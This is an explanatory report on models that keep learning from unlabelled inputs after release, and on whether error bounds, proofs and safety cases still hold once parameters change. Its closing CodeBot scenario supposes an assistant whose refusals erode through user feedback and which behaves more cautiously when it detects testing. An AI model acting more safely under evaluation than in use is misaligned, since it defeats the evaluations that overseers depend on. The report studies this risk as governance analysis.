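# Learning from unlabelled inputs after release, and whether safety guarantees survive it

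## How a released model learns without labels, and what a guarantee says

Test-time adaptation means changing a machine-learning model's parameters after its release, using the inputs it receives in ordinary use, without the correct answers. Parameters are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Developers traditionally set them by training the model on examples with known answers, then test and release the model without changing them again. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, date the current wave of research to about 2020 and trace the idea back to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who advised against solving a general problem when one needs only a particular answer.

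Adapting a model after release is attractive because conditions in use rarely match the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) mentions different cameras, road scenes from different cities and imaging devices in different hospitals. But every assurance a developer gathers before release, whether a test score, a mathematical proof or a written argument for safety, concerns the source model, which has the parameters as they stood on release day. The adapted model, which answers after one or more updates, is a different function that may well be better but that nobody has tested.

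### A classifier's day without labels

Suppose a delivery van has a camera and a classifier that sorts each picture of the road into "clear" or "hazard". The classifier was trained on pictures taken on bright, dry days. At eight in the morning the new pictures resemble the training set, but by ten fog has lowered their contrast and more of the predictions are close to 50/50. Nobody marks the predictions right or wrong, so the system needs a loss proxy, a quantity it can compute without labels and use in place of the error.

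A popular choice is entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is: H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers. A prediction of 60% clear and 40% hazard has an entropy of 0.67. At 90% and 10% the figure is 0.33. The system works out which small change in the parameters would lower the entropy on the current batch of pictures, and makes that change. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, write the step as

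θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α ∇L(x(t); θ(t)),

where θ stands for the parameters, x(t) for the batch at step t, L for the proxy and α for the step size. No correct answer appears in the formula, which is why the method works in a van. It is also the weakness, because entropy falls just as readily when the model becomes surer of a wrong answer. Other methods use a pseudo-label, meaning the model's own best guess treated as if it were correct, or a side task whose answer the input itself supplies, such as filling in a masked patch of the picture. For a language model the side task can be predicting the next word of the prompt.

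### What moves inside the model

The lightest option leaves every trained weight alone and changes only normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal g by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and then apply a trained scale γ and shift β:

output = γ (g − μ)/σ + β.

Suppose a signal such as edge strength had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog lowers these to 6 and 1. A fairly sharp edge in fog might register 7. Normalising with the training statistics gives (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, which corresponds to a weak edge. Normalising with the fog statistics gives (7 − 6)/1 = +1, so the later layers receive the kind of value that a sharp edge produced on a clear day. *NOTE* (2022), a paper on adapting to streams in which successive inputs resemble each other, describes taking these statistics from the latest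 batch as a common practice. The estimate depends on what the batch contains, so if the van spends a minute behind one lorry, the statistics reflect that lorry as much as the fog.

Many methods also adjust γ and β by gradient steps. Maharana and colleagues report that these make up under 1% of the parameters. Gradient steps don't update μ and σ, which are running measurements, but changing them changes the model's answers, so for safety purposes they count as parameters.

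A middle option is to add a small new module, called an adapter, and train only that. A layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix has a million weights, while an adapter made from a 1,000 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 1,000 matrix has 8,000. The original weights don't change, so removing the adapter restores the source model. The most flexible option is to update all the weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bad signal can then damage both the internal representation and the final decision, and recommends the smallest update that captures the expected change. Gradient steps also need extra memory, even when they change few parameters. On ViT-Base, a standard image model, the survey reports that one widely used entropy method takes 5,165 MB, compared with 832 MB for prediction alone.

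### When the updates happen, and how long they last

Suppose the van processes one batch a minute for ten hours. If it keeps the update from each batch, it will have used 600 successive models by evening. A hundred vans that learn separately will end the day with a hundred different models, and none of them will be the model in the test report.

This kind of learning is online, meaning that data arrive in sequence, the system uses each batch once, and what it learns from earlier batches carries over to later ones. It is also self-adaptive, because the system produces its own training signal and applies the update without a person choosing it. Transductive learning is a separate idea that can overlap with online learning. In transductive learning, the learner has the particular inputs whose answers it must give and seeks only those answers. If the depot collects the day's 30,000 pictures overnight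 and lets the model study the whole set over several passes before labelling them, the learning is transductive but no longer online. Liang and colleagues use "transductive" for exactly this whole-set case. They also describe an in-between case in which the system adapts to each batch separately and carries nothing over.

Whether a model answers before or after it updates affects what a developer can test. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) has the model answer first and update afterwards. In the version that Liang and colleagues define, the update comes first, so a picture helps change the model that then classifies it. A developer can't test that model beforehand because it doesn't exist until the picture arrives.

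Updates also differ in how long they last. A system with episodic updates discards the change after each answer or task and returns to the source model, while one with persistent updates keeps it. Mud on a camera lens spoils a few answers from an episodic system, but a persistent one goes on using parameters fitted to muddy pictures after someone has wiped the lens, until later updates or a reset undo them. Niu and colleagues treat how long an update lasts as independent of how much data goes into it, so a system can learn from a single picture and keep the result for months, or learn from a long sequence and then discard the result.

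Updates that persist can cause catastrophic forgetting. In ordinary continual learning, where labels are available, the term refers to lost skill on earlier training tasks. Maharana and colleagues observe that in test-time adaptation, the model instead loses the general performance that developers had validated in the source model before deployment. On this account, forgetting erodes the properties that a guarantee describes.

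### Three ways for the world to drift from the test

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained and tested on. Three kinds matter most, and the van can encounter all of them in a day. In what follows, x is the input, y is the correct answer and p is probability.

Fog causes a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation between input and answer, p(y|x), does not. The pictures look different, but a fallen branch is still a hazard. Most of the research deals with this case.

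In the afternoon the van leaves town for a mountain road, where hazards make up one picture in five, up from one in fifty. The hazards look the same as before, so p(x|y) is unchanged, but the class frequencies p(y) are different. This is called label shift. A standard example is medical screening, where a model trained on a balanced mix of healthy and diseased cases is used in a region where the disease is common.

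After sunset the temperature falls below zero, and a dark sheen on the asphalt that had meant harmless damp now means ice. The pictures can be identical to those of an hour earlier, so the right answer has changed while p(x) has not. This is concept shift. When only the right answers change, no amount of studying unlabelled pictures can reveal it.

Real shifts often combine several types. Xiao and Snoek list a fourth type, conditional shift, in which each class is as frequent as before but looks different. Maharana and colleagues illustrate it with a "car" class made up of sedans in training and trucks in use. All four types assume that the list of possible classes is still complete. An image of a landslide, given to a classifier whose only classes are kinds of vehicle, fits none of them, and most of the methods Maharana and colleagues survey do not handle such inputs.

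### Stored notes and changed weights

Changing its parameters is only one way a released system can retain experience. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems by where they store that experience.

| Level | What carries experience forward | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Each query stands alone |
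| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes and reads | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based | The model's own parameters | Across sessions |

A chatbot that uses what its user wrote five minutes ago is learning in context. If it saves "prefers metric units" to a file and reads the file next week, its learning is storage-based. Both kinds of learning are already in wide use, but Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changing a large language model's weights after deployment as an active research area. One system can combine these levels, and learning in storage or parameters can run separately for each user or centrally for everyone. The classification excludes new versions from the developer and one-off retraining at a user's request, because a person decides on those.

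From here on, this report covers parameter-based learning, which it separates from storage because a weight update is harder to isolate than a stored note. An auditor can read a stored note, delete it, or test the unchanged weights with and without it. A single gradient step on foggy pictures, however, changes parameters that the model also uses to classify pictures of bright streets, and it leaves no separate "fog" entry to delete. Undoing the update requires a saved copy of the old parameters or, if the update is held in an adapter, removing the adapter.

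A system's memory can still cause safety problems when its weights are fixed. Niu and colleagues warn that a memory store can grow stale or contaminated, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say the safety behaviour of current language models can already degrade within a single long conversation. In those cases, though, the system is at least still using the weights that the developer tested.

### What a guarantee names

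A guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds for a stated model under stated conditions, either with certainty or at a stated level of confidence. Guarantees for machine-learning systems come in roughly three forms, which differ considerably in strength.

A statistical bound is an upper limit on the error rate across a whole population, calculated from a test on labelled examples from that population. It limits how often mistakes happen but does not rule out any particular mistake.

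A formal proof covers every member of a set of inputs, including those nobody has tried. For example, a toy classifier might compute a score of 2a − b + 0.5 from two measurements, a and b, and answer "clear" whenever the score is positive. If a can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, where it equals 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. The classifier therefore answers "clear" for all the infinitely many inputs in that range, with certainty rather than high probability. Verification software can carry ranges like these through each layer of a real network. If an update changes the 2 to 1.5 and the 0.5 to −0.4, the lowest score becomes 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the property no longer holds. A smaller update might have preserved it, but someone would have to redo the calculation to know. The proof also covers only what the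 classifier answers, not whether the answer is correct. If "clear" describes a road, ice can make that answer wrong for inputs within the proven range.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants. For the van, the top claim might be that the hazard warning is acceptably safe on town roads, below 50 km/h, with a driver at the wheel. Narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence: a test result for the error rate, a proof for small changes in brightness, and records showing that drivers respond to warnings. Updating the classifier doesn't affect the speed limiter, but the test result and the proof apply to the source model, so any step of the argument that relies on them needs either fresh evidence or a reason why the old evidence still applies.

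### Sixty errors in two thousand pictures

The statistical bound is the easiest to analyze because its premises are few and explicit. Suppose the developer runs the source model on 2,000 independent labelled test pictures and counts 60 errors, a measured error rate of 3%. The true error rate, over the whole population of such pictures, could be higher if the sample happened to be easy.

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits how unlucky the draw can be. In the form that *AutoSpec* (2024), a paper on generating specifications for neural networks, gives, it concerns n independent quantities between 0 and 1 with a common mean. Here each quantity is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The chance that the sample average misses the true mean by ε or more, in one chosen direction, is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives the ceiling that *When Is Accuracy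 Evidence?* (2026) uses for a fixed classifier:

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00. Dividing by 4,000 gives 0.00075, whose square root is about 0.027. So, with 95% confidence, the true error is at most 3% + 2.7%, or about 5.7%. The 95% describes the procedure. If many developers each drew their own 2,000 pictures and did this calculation, at most one in twenty would get an upper limit below the true error.

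Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it uses only the fact that the errors lie between 0 and 1. The binomial method that *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) attributes to John Langford uses the exact error count and gives about 3.7% here. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Neither a better method nor more pictures will make the guarantee hold if one of its premises is false.

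One premise of the bound is that the test pictures come from the same population as the pictures in use, and on the mountain road they do not. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 test pictures showed hazards, and the model's 60 errors were 8 missed hazards (20% of the 40) and 52 false alarms on the other 1,960 pictures (about 2.7%). If both rates stay the same but hazards rise to one picture in five, the overall error becomes 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.7%, or about 6.1%, which is above the 5.7% ceiling. The error rises only because hazards are more common, since neither the model nor the look of the hazards has changed. The bound still holds for town roads, but it never covered the mountain road.

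The other premise is that the classifier now in use is the one that made the 60 errors. An update makes this premise false, even if the van stays in town and the weather doesn't change. Each 0 or 1 in the sum recorded whether the source model erred on a particular picture, and nobody has recorded those values for the adapted model.

A developer can repair the guarantee for town roads by running the adapted model on the same 2,000 labelled pictures and counting its errors again, provided that no update has drawn on those pictures or on the results of earlier tests with them. For all 600 of the day's models to satisfy their bounds together at 95% confidence, each bound needs a stricter δ of 0.05/600, which widens the margin from 2.7 to a still tolerable 4.8 percentage points. If the test pictures did feed the updates, the formula no longer applies as it stands, because the model may have fitted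 the quirks of that sample. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) works through the error of applying it anyway. Hoeffding's inequality shows that few samples are misleading for any one fixed classifier, so it doesn't cover a classifier that was shaped by the sample.

Some bounds hold for every classifier of a given type at once, however it was obtained, so they cover this case too, but they are loose. Under the version in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, a simple linear classifier with ten input features and the same 3% measured error would get an upper bound of about 60% on its true error.

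Counting errors again on the old pictures does not bound the error in fog, however. Such a bound requires labelled pictures taken in fog, and the van was adapting because the developer had none. A van whose model never changes also has no valid bound in fog. Freezing the parameters preserves the assumption about the model, but the assumption about the inputs still fails.

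## The case for letting a released model keep learning

Neither the frozen classifier nor the adapted one has a valid error bound in fog, so the choice between them depends on which makes fewer dangerous mistakes. People who favour learning after release begin their argument with that comparison.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives three practical reasons to adapt a model during use. The developer may be unable to ship the training data with the model, reprocessing those data may take too much computation, and the unadapted model may be too inaccurate to do its job. The third reason is the one that bears on safety. Collecting labelled pictures of fog and retraining takes time, and until then the van either stays in the depot or drives with a classifier that nobody has tested in fog. If it drives, the decision to leave the model alone also leads to missed hazards.

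The shift can be much less obvious than fog. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and researchers later built a second test set for it, following the original procedure as closely as they could. People can't see a difference between the two sets. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that one classifier had an error of 8.9% on the 10,000 original test pictures and 17.4% on the 2,000 new ones. Applied to the original result, Hoeffding's formula gives a ceiling on the true error of about 10.1% at 95% confidence. The same formula puts the true error on the new population above about 14.7%, so bad luck in drawing the new pictures can't account for the gap. A developer who relied on the original guarantee would have badly underestimated the error on the new pictures, even though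 the model's parameters hadn't changed.

The case for adaptation is comparative, so it depends on how much error adaptation removes, and under what conditions.

### Learning from a rotated picture

Test-time training learns from a side task, and Sun and colleagues chose rotation. Their network has a shared trunk and two branches, one that names the object in a picture and one that predicts how far the picture has turned from upright. Before release, the developer trains both branches together. After release, the system does the following with each new picture:

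1. It makes several randomly cropped and mirrored copies and rotates them by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Because the software did the rotating, it has the correct angles.
2. It takes gradient steps on the trunk to reduce the error in predicting those angles.
3. It names the object, using the updated trunk and the unchanged object branch.
4. It then either restores the old trunk, which makes the update episodic, or keeps the new one for the next picture.

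The episodic version took ten gradient steps per picture and the persistent version took one. Sun and colleagues tested both on ImageNet-C, which consists of ordinary photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather and compression at five levels of severity. These are some of the accuracies at the highest level:

| Pictures | Fixed model | Episodic updates | Persistent updates |
|---|---|---|---|
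| Original, undamaged | 68.9% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 15.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 1.3% | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| Glass blur | 6.6% | 6.8% | 6.6% |

In fog, the persistent version is right three times as often as the fixed model, and on undamaged pictures it loses only a tenth of a point. This is among the strongest evidence for adaptation. However, most of the gain comes from keeping the updates, which also lets the model move furthest from what the developer tested. The result for undamaged pictures also comes from a stream containing nothing else, so it doesn't measure how a trunk fitted to fog performs when the pictures become clear again.

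Learning to predict rotation angles can improve object naming because both tasks use the same trunk. Suppose the trunk had two parameters, and the gradient of the naming error was (3, 1) while that of the rotation error was (1, 2). Their inner product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Because this is positive, a small gradient step on the rotation error also reduces the naming error. If the rotation gradient were (−1, 2), the inner product would be −1, and the same kind of step would increase the naming error. Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the naming error whenever the inner product is sufficiently positive, provided the naming error is a smooth, convex function of the parameters. Real networks don't satisfy that condition, but across 75 sets of corrupted pictures the inner product still correlated strongly with the improvement, at 0.93 for episodic updates and 0.89 for persistent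 ones.

The side task can fail. In one set of video frames, test-time training did not improve recognition of aeroplanes. Many of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane in an empty sky often has no obvious right way up. The van cannot check the inner product itself, because the naming gradient depends on the correct answer, which the van doesn't have.

Sun and colleagues also worry less about forgetting than most researchers do. They compared persistent updates with a method that had the entire unlabelled test set in advance and looked for features suited to both old and new pictures. The persistent updates did better on 13 of the 15 corruptions, despite having less information. Their explanation is that a model that only has to cope with present conditions can drop what it no longer needs. That trade is reasonable for a camera that has moved permanently to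 a new site, but less so for a van that will soon be driving in sunshine again.

### How many foggy pictures are enough

Re-estimating the normalisation statistics requires no side task and no gradient steps, but a handful of pictures gives a poor estimate of a mean. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, deal with this by blending the old statistics with the new:

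blended mean = (N × training mean + n × new mean) / (N + n).

Here n is the number of new pictures, and N is the number of pictures the training statistics count as. The variance is blended the same way. In the earlier example, average edge strength was 10 in training and 6 in fog. With N at 16, a batch of 8 foggy pictures gives a blended mean of 8.7, and a batch of 64 gives 6.8.

On ImageNet-C, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight pictures, and to 50.7% when the network could use all 50,000 pictures with the same corruption. The method improved all 25 standard pretrained models that Schneider and colleagues tried.

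Adaptation did not help networks that other researchers had pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, however. The largest got slightly worse, with its corruption error (measured relative to an older network) rising from 45.7% to 47.3%. This weakens the argument that refusing to adapt makes a model less safe, because a developer may be able to get much of the same robustness before release, when testing is still possible. The two approaches can also be combined. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered pictures scored 58.1% without adaptation, higher than the ordinary network with it, and using new statistics raised its score to 64.5%.

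### One entropy step by hand

Rotation requires the developer to train the model with an extra branch, but Tent, a method from Wang and colleagues, works on a model that somebody else has already trained. It discards the training statistics and, for each batch, computes new ones, makes predictions, measures their average entropy, and slightly adjusts each scale γ and shift β to reduce that entropy. The update comes after the predictions, so it affects only the next batch.

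A single prediction is enough to follow the arithmetic. Say the classifier gives "hazard" a probability p of 0.70. Networks work internally with a score called a logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which here is 0.847. For two classes, the gradient of entropy with respect to that score is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p) = −0.847 × 0.70 × 0.30 = −0.178.

A step of size 1 against the gradient raises the logit to 1.025 and the probability of a hazard to about 0.736. Entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.577. The calculation is the same whether the picture shows a fallen branch or a shadow. The update makes the model slightly more confident in a correct answer if the picture shows a branch, but it lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.264 if the picture shows a shadow.

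A step like this on a lone prediction can't fix a mistake, since it only pushes the probability further towards the side it is already on. Tent can change answers because all the pictures in a batch share the same γ and β. Suppose two pictures have hazard logits of 2.0 and −0.2, or probabilities of 88% and 45%, and one shared shift moves both logits. The first picture pushes the shift up by 0.210 and the second pushes it down by 0.050, so the first unit step, which averages the two, raises both logits by 0.08. After three steps the second picture's logit has crossed zero, and the classifier now calls it a hazard. This corrects an error if the two pictures show the same branch from near and far, but if the confident prediction was wrong, the second picture is now misclassified too.

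Tent therefore relies on confident predictions being right more often than doubtful ones. Wang and colleagues found that pattern in corrupted pictures. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all five severities, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone and 50.2% for adversarial noise training, a leading way to harden a model before release. They also report that Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits was applied to photographs of house numbers.

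### Treating guesses as answers

Pseudo-labelling relies on the same assumption more directly, by training on the model's best guess as if it were the correct label. For the 70% prediction above, the gradient is −(1 − p) = −0.30, so a unit step raises the probability to about 0.76, further than an entropy step does. To limit the effect of wrong guesses, the method normally uses only predictions above a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude this picture.

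Wang and colleagues compared Tent with pseudo-labelling on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10. The unadapted model had an error of 40.8%. Updating the normalisation statistics accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the error to 17.3%. Pseudo-labelling reduced it to 15.7% and Tent to 14.3%.

Later methods combine the two ideas. Liang and colleagues describe EATA, which minimises entropy but updates only on inputs whose entropy is already low, and SAR, which looks for parameter settings where small changes barely affect the entropy. Both are meant to stop unreliable inputs from steering the model. Whether such filters keep working over months of use is a separate question.

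### When the road doesn't wait

Most of these experiments set no limit on how long the system could spend on each batch. In *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, pictures arrive at a constant speed, and while a method is still processing one batch, the latest version of the model classifies any new ones without learning from them. Tent is slow enough that it learns from only one batch in three. Its average error on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions rose from 57.3% to 61.6% under this constraint, compared with 82.0% for the unadapted model. EATA's error rose from 52.0% to 55.6%. A slower method, which adjusts the model to each picture using many altered copies of that picture, lost nearly all of its benefit.

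Much of the gain therefore survives a realistic time limit, at least for the faster methods. But even the best of these systems is wrong about half the time, which is too often for a hazard warning. The benchmarks support the comparative claim, but they don't show whether either model should be on the road. They are also easier than a day's driving. The corruptions are synthetic, and both Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues shuffled the test pictures, whereas a van sees long runs of similar scenes, which can contribute to collapse.

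### Reading the question before answering it

Entropy minimisation transfers badly to language models. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Tent to Meta's Llama3-8B in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, its score on geography questions fell from 0.245 to 0.078. (The score measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.) They attribute the drop to the entropy objective, which does not account for how each word a language model writes depends on the words before it.

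Their alternative trains the model on the user's text instead of the model's own output. It minimises perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the passage's tokens (words or parts of words). If a model gives the four tokens of a short prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the perplexity is about 4.5, roughly as if each token had been chosen from four or five equally likely ones. The model learns little from prompts with a perplexity below about 20, so the method skips them and gives more weight to the prompts that the model predicts worst. It updates a small adapter, which in their tests preserved the model's earlier mathematical skill better than updating all the weights did.

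Training a model to predict questions better improves its answers only if the two tasks change the shared parameters in compatible directions. This is the same inner-product condition as before. Hu and colleagues checked it on 400 batches of questions with known answers, and it held in 98.75% of them.

The main results come from a setting in which the model studies the whole set of unanswered questions and then answers them. Hu and colleagues also ran an online version, which updates once every 100 questions. For Llama3-8B the scores were:

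| Subject | Source model | Whole set studied | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

The paper's headline result is an improvement of at least 20% on specialist knowledge, but Llama2-13B gained only about 16% on finance even in the whole-set setting. Llama3-8B's gains in medicine and finance shrink to about 5 or 6% in the online setting, which is closer to how a deployed chatbot would learn. Overlap with a reference answer is also a weak measure of whether medical advice is correct, so these results are better evidence of fluency in the subject than of safety.

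### Voting on unanswered questions

A model can learn from its own most common answer when problems have short, checkable answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each unlabelled question and uses the most common one as a pseudo-label. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. Reinforcement learning then uses 32 of the 64 samples to adjust the weights and make rewarded answers more likely.

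The correct answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers, the right answer will usually win and training will reinforce it. But if 30% of its answers are right and 40% contain the same algebra mistake, training will reinforce the mistake.

The method produced large gains on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although five other models gained between one and five points. The trained models also scored higher than the original models did with voting. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to beneficial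 feedback, in which a better model produces more accurate votes and therefore better pseudo-labels.

These scores are for the same questions the model had practised on, without their answers, for up to 80 rounds, which makes this transductive learning in the terms used earlier. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark also improved results on the others, which suggests the model learned more than what was specific to that benchmark. Still, the model has no time for this much practice when a user asks a question once and expects an answer within seconds.

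Work in 2026 has mostly tried to make the vote more reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and then wins a larger share of the vote in each round, and uses an external tool to check the candidates. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong and otherwise trains the model away from unlikely answers. It also lists several related methods, including one that gives answers partial credit instead of all-or-nothing rewards. The case for using a model's own votes after release still has a sizeable gap, because the field lacks a formal account of when those votes are reliable, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. That paper also notes reports of collapse.

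### Storing a long document in the weights

A model can also use weight updates as a kind of memory. Ordinarily, a chatbot keeps a long document available as text and consults it for every new word, which takes more computation as the document grows. It could instead work through the document piece by piece, adjusting some of its weights to predict the text better, and then draw on the changed weights in later answers.

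*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes Titans, a design that Google Research published in December 2024. Titans runs a small memory module beside a larger core model. The module updates its own weights whenever an input is surprising, while the core stays frozen. This is one of the more conservative forms of continued learning for safety, because a developer can find the part that changes and reset it. The module still influences what the whole system writes, so testing the core alone doesn't establish how the system will behave.

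### What is actually in use

Very little of this has reached general-purpose products. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Transformer reports that the weights of leading models stay frozen after deployment. When Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, recalls something about a user, it is reading stored text. The 2026 paper on majority-vote reliability still describes the usual practice as training a model first and fixing its parameters before deployment.

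Wilf-Townsend mentions that the coding company Cursor updates Tab, its code-suggestion model, several times a day. Frequent updates aren't evidence of learning from unlabelled inputs, because a code editor can record whether a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the developer can retrain on those records. This feedback is noisy, since people accept bad code too, but it comes from outside the model. The developer can also test each new version before releasing it. A van that adjusts itself to fog gets no such feedback, and its changes take effect without a pause for testing.

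Companies have reason to be cautious about letting a released model keep learning. Transformer points out that if a chatbot's weights changed with every piece of user feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could eventually wear away its original training. But companies also have a commercial reason to allow it, because a system that learns on the job would be worth a great deal to employers. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

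AI safety researchers disagree about when continually learning agents will become widespread. In an informal survey that drew ten responses, five of the seven people who answered a question about this put the chance of it happening within three years below 50%. But four of the six who answered a related question thought it more likely than not that the first transformative systems, able to do most of the world's paid work, would learn this way. The sample is tiny, and some respondents may count an agent as continually learning if it stores notes in memory without changing its weights.

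## The case for freezing the model and testing every new version

People who want released models to stay fixed can accept that adaptation often removes errors. Their objection is about what a developer can still claim once the model has changed. The argument has three premises:

1. Evidence of safety is evidence about the particular model that somebody tested.
2. An update turns that model into a different one.
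3. Unless somebody establishes a link between the two, evidence about the old model doesn't support claims about the new one.

If all three hold, a developer who wants to keep making safety claims should leave the parameters alone between tests and test each new version before releasing it. The developer can still retrain the model, even every week, as long as no change takes effect before anyone has tested it.

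### One test report for a hundred vans

Engineers constantly draw conclusions about things they haven't tested, which makes the first premise sound too strict, but they rely on evidence linking those things to what they did test. A factory can break a few bolts from a batch and ship the rest because its records show that the whole batch came from the same steel and the same process.

Software offers a better link between the tested system and those in use because it can be copied exactly. If a hundred delivery vans carry identical parameters, one test on 2,000 pictures applies to them all, as does the 5.7% ceiling it sets on the error rate for town roads. Once the vans start learning separately, their parameters differ and the test no longer covers them.

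Exact copies also help after an accident. An investigator can load the same version, give it the saved picture and see whether it misses the fallen branch again. With a van that learns, this works only if somebody saved the parameters as they were when the accident happened. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, expects learning in use to make the causes of harm harder to identify, since the fault could lie in the original training, the later learning or a combination of the two.

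Outsiders often have to take the developer's word that the deployed model is the one evaluators tested. The Initiative itself says AI companies reveal little about how often they update their models. Freezing a model supports a public safety claim only if someone outside the company can check which version is running.

### When a change is small enough

The second premise is true of a model's parameters but not always of its answers. Many networks contain units that block negative signals and pass positive ones on unchanged. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a unit and halving all those that lead out of it leaves every answer the same, so there would be no reason to repeat a safety test. The case therefore depends mostly on the third premise, and on whether even a very small update invalidates the evidence.

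A proof about the old model can carry over to an updated one if someone calculates how much the update can change the score. The toy classifier described earlier computes the score 2a − b + 0.5, which never falls below 1.0 over the proven range of inputs. Suppose an update may change each of the three numbers in that formula (2, −1 and 0.5) by at most 0.01. Since a is at most 0.6 and b at most 0.3, the score can change by at most 0.006 + 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.019. It therefore stays above 0.98, and the classifier still answers "clear" throughout the range.

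The van's statistical bound has a similar link, and it needs no labels. The adapted model can be wrong only on pictures where the source model was also wrong or where the two models disagree. Its error rate is therefore at most the source model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose the developer runs both models on 20,000 fresh pictures of town roads not used in the update, and the models disagree on 100. By Hoeffding's formula, the true rate of disagreement is below about 1.4%, so the upper bound on the error rate rises from 5.7% to about 7.1%. The 5.7% and 1.4% bounds each have 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90%. The evidence is weaker but still valid. However, this method can never show that the update improved the model, because it can only raise the bound.

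Averages like these can also hide a safety failure. Suppose one in every thousand messages to a chatbot is a harmful request, and the chatbot refuses them all. An update that changes only one answer in a thousand could turn every one of those refusals into compliance, raising the harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils) from 0% to 100%. To rule this out, the developer has to compare the old and new models on harmful requests specifically, which means repeating part of the safety test.

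An update therefore doesn't necessarily void all the earlier evidence, but whoever makes it has to show that the evidence still applies. They also have to judge whether the update is small by how much it changes the answers that matter for safety, not just by the distance between parameters. The Initiative proposes requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation if it moves too far, but admits that nobody has fully developed such a scheme. Freezing the model keeps that distance at zero, so nobody has to choose a limit.

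### CodeBot after six months

The Initiative imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot to show how the link can fail without anyone noticing. Before release, evaluators pass CodeBot after finding that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, and their reactions change its weights.

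Some of those users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns from them and becomes better at exploiting software than its test report indicates. Other users push back when it refuses, explaining that they need the code for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Many of them are telling the truth, so an update rule that rewards satisfied users makes CodeBot refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. CodeBot might also become more cautious in conversations that look like tests, with formal wording and systematic probing, than with ordinary customers, so a new evaluation would overstate its safety.

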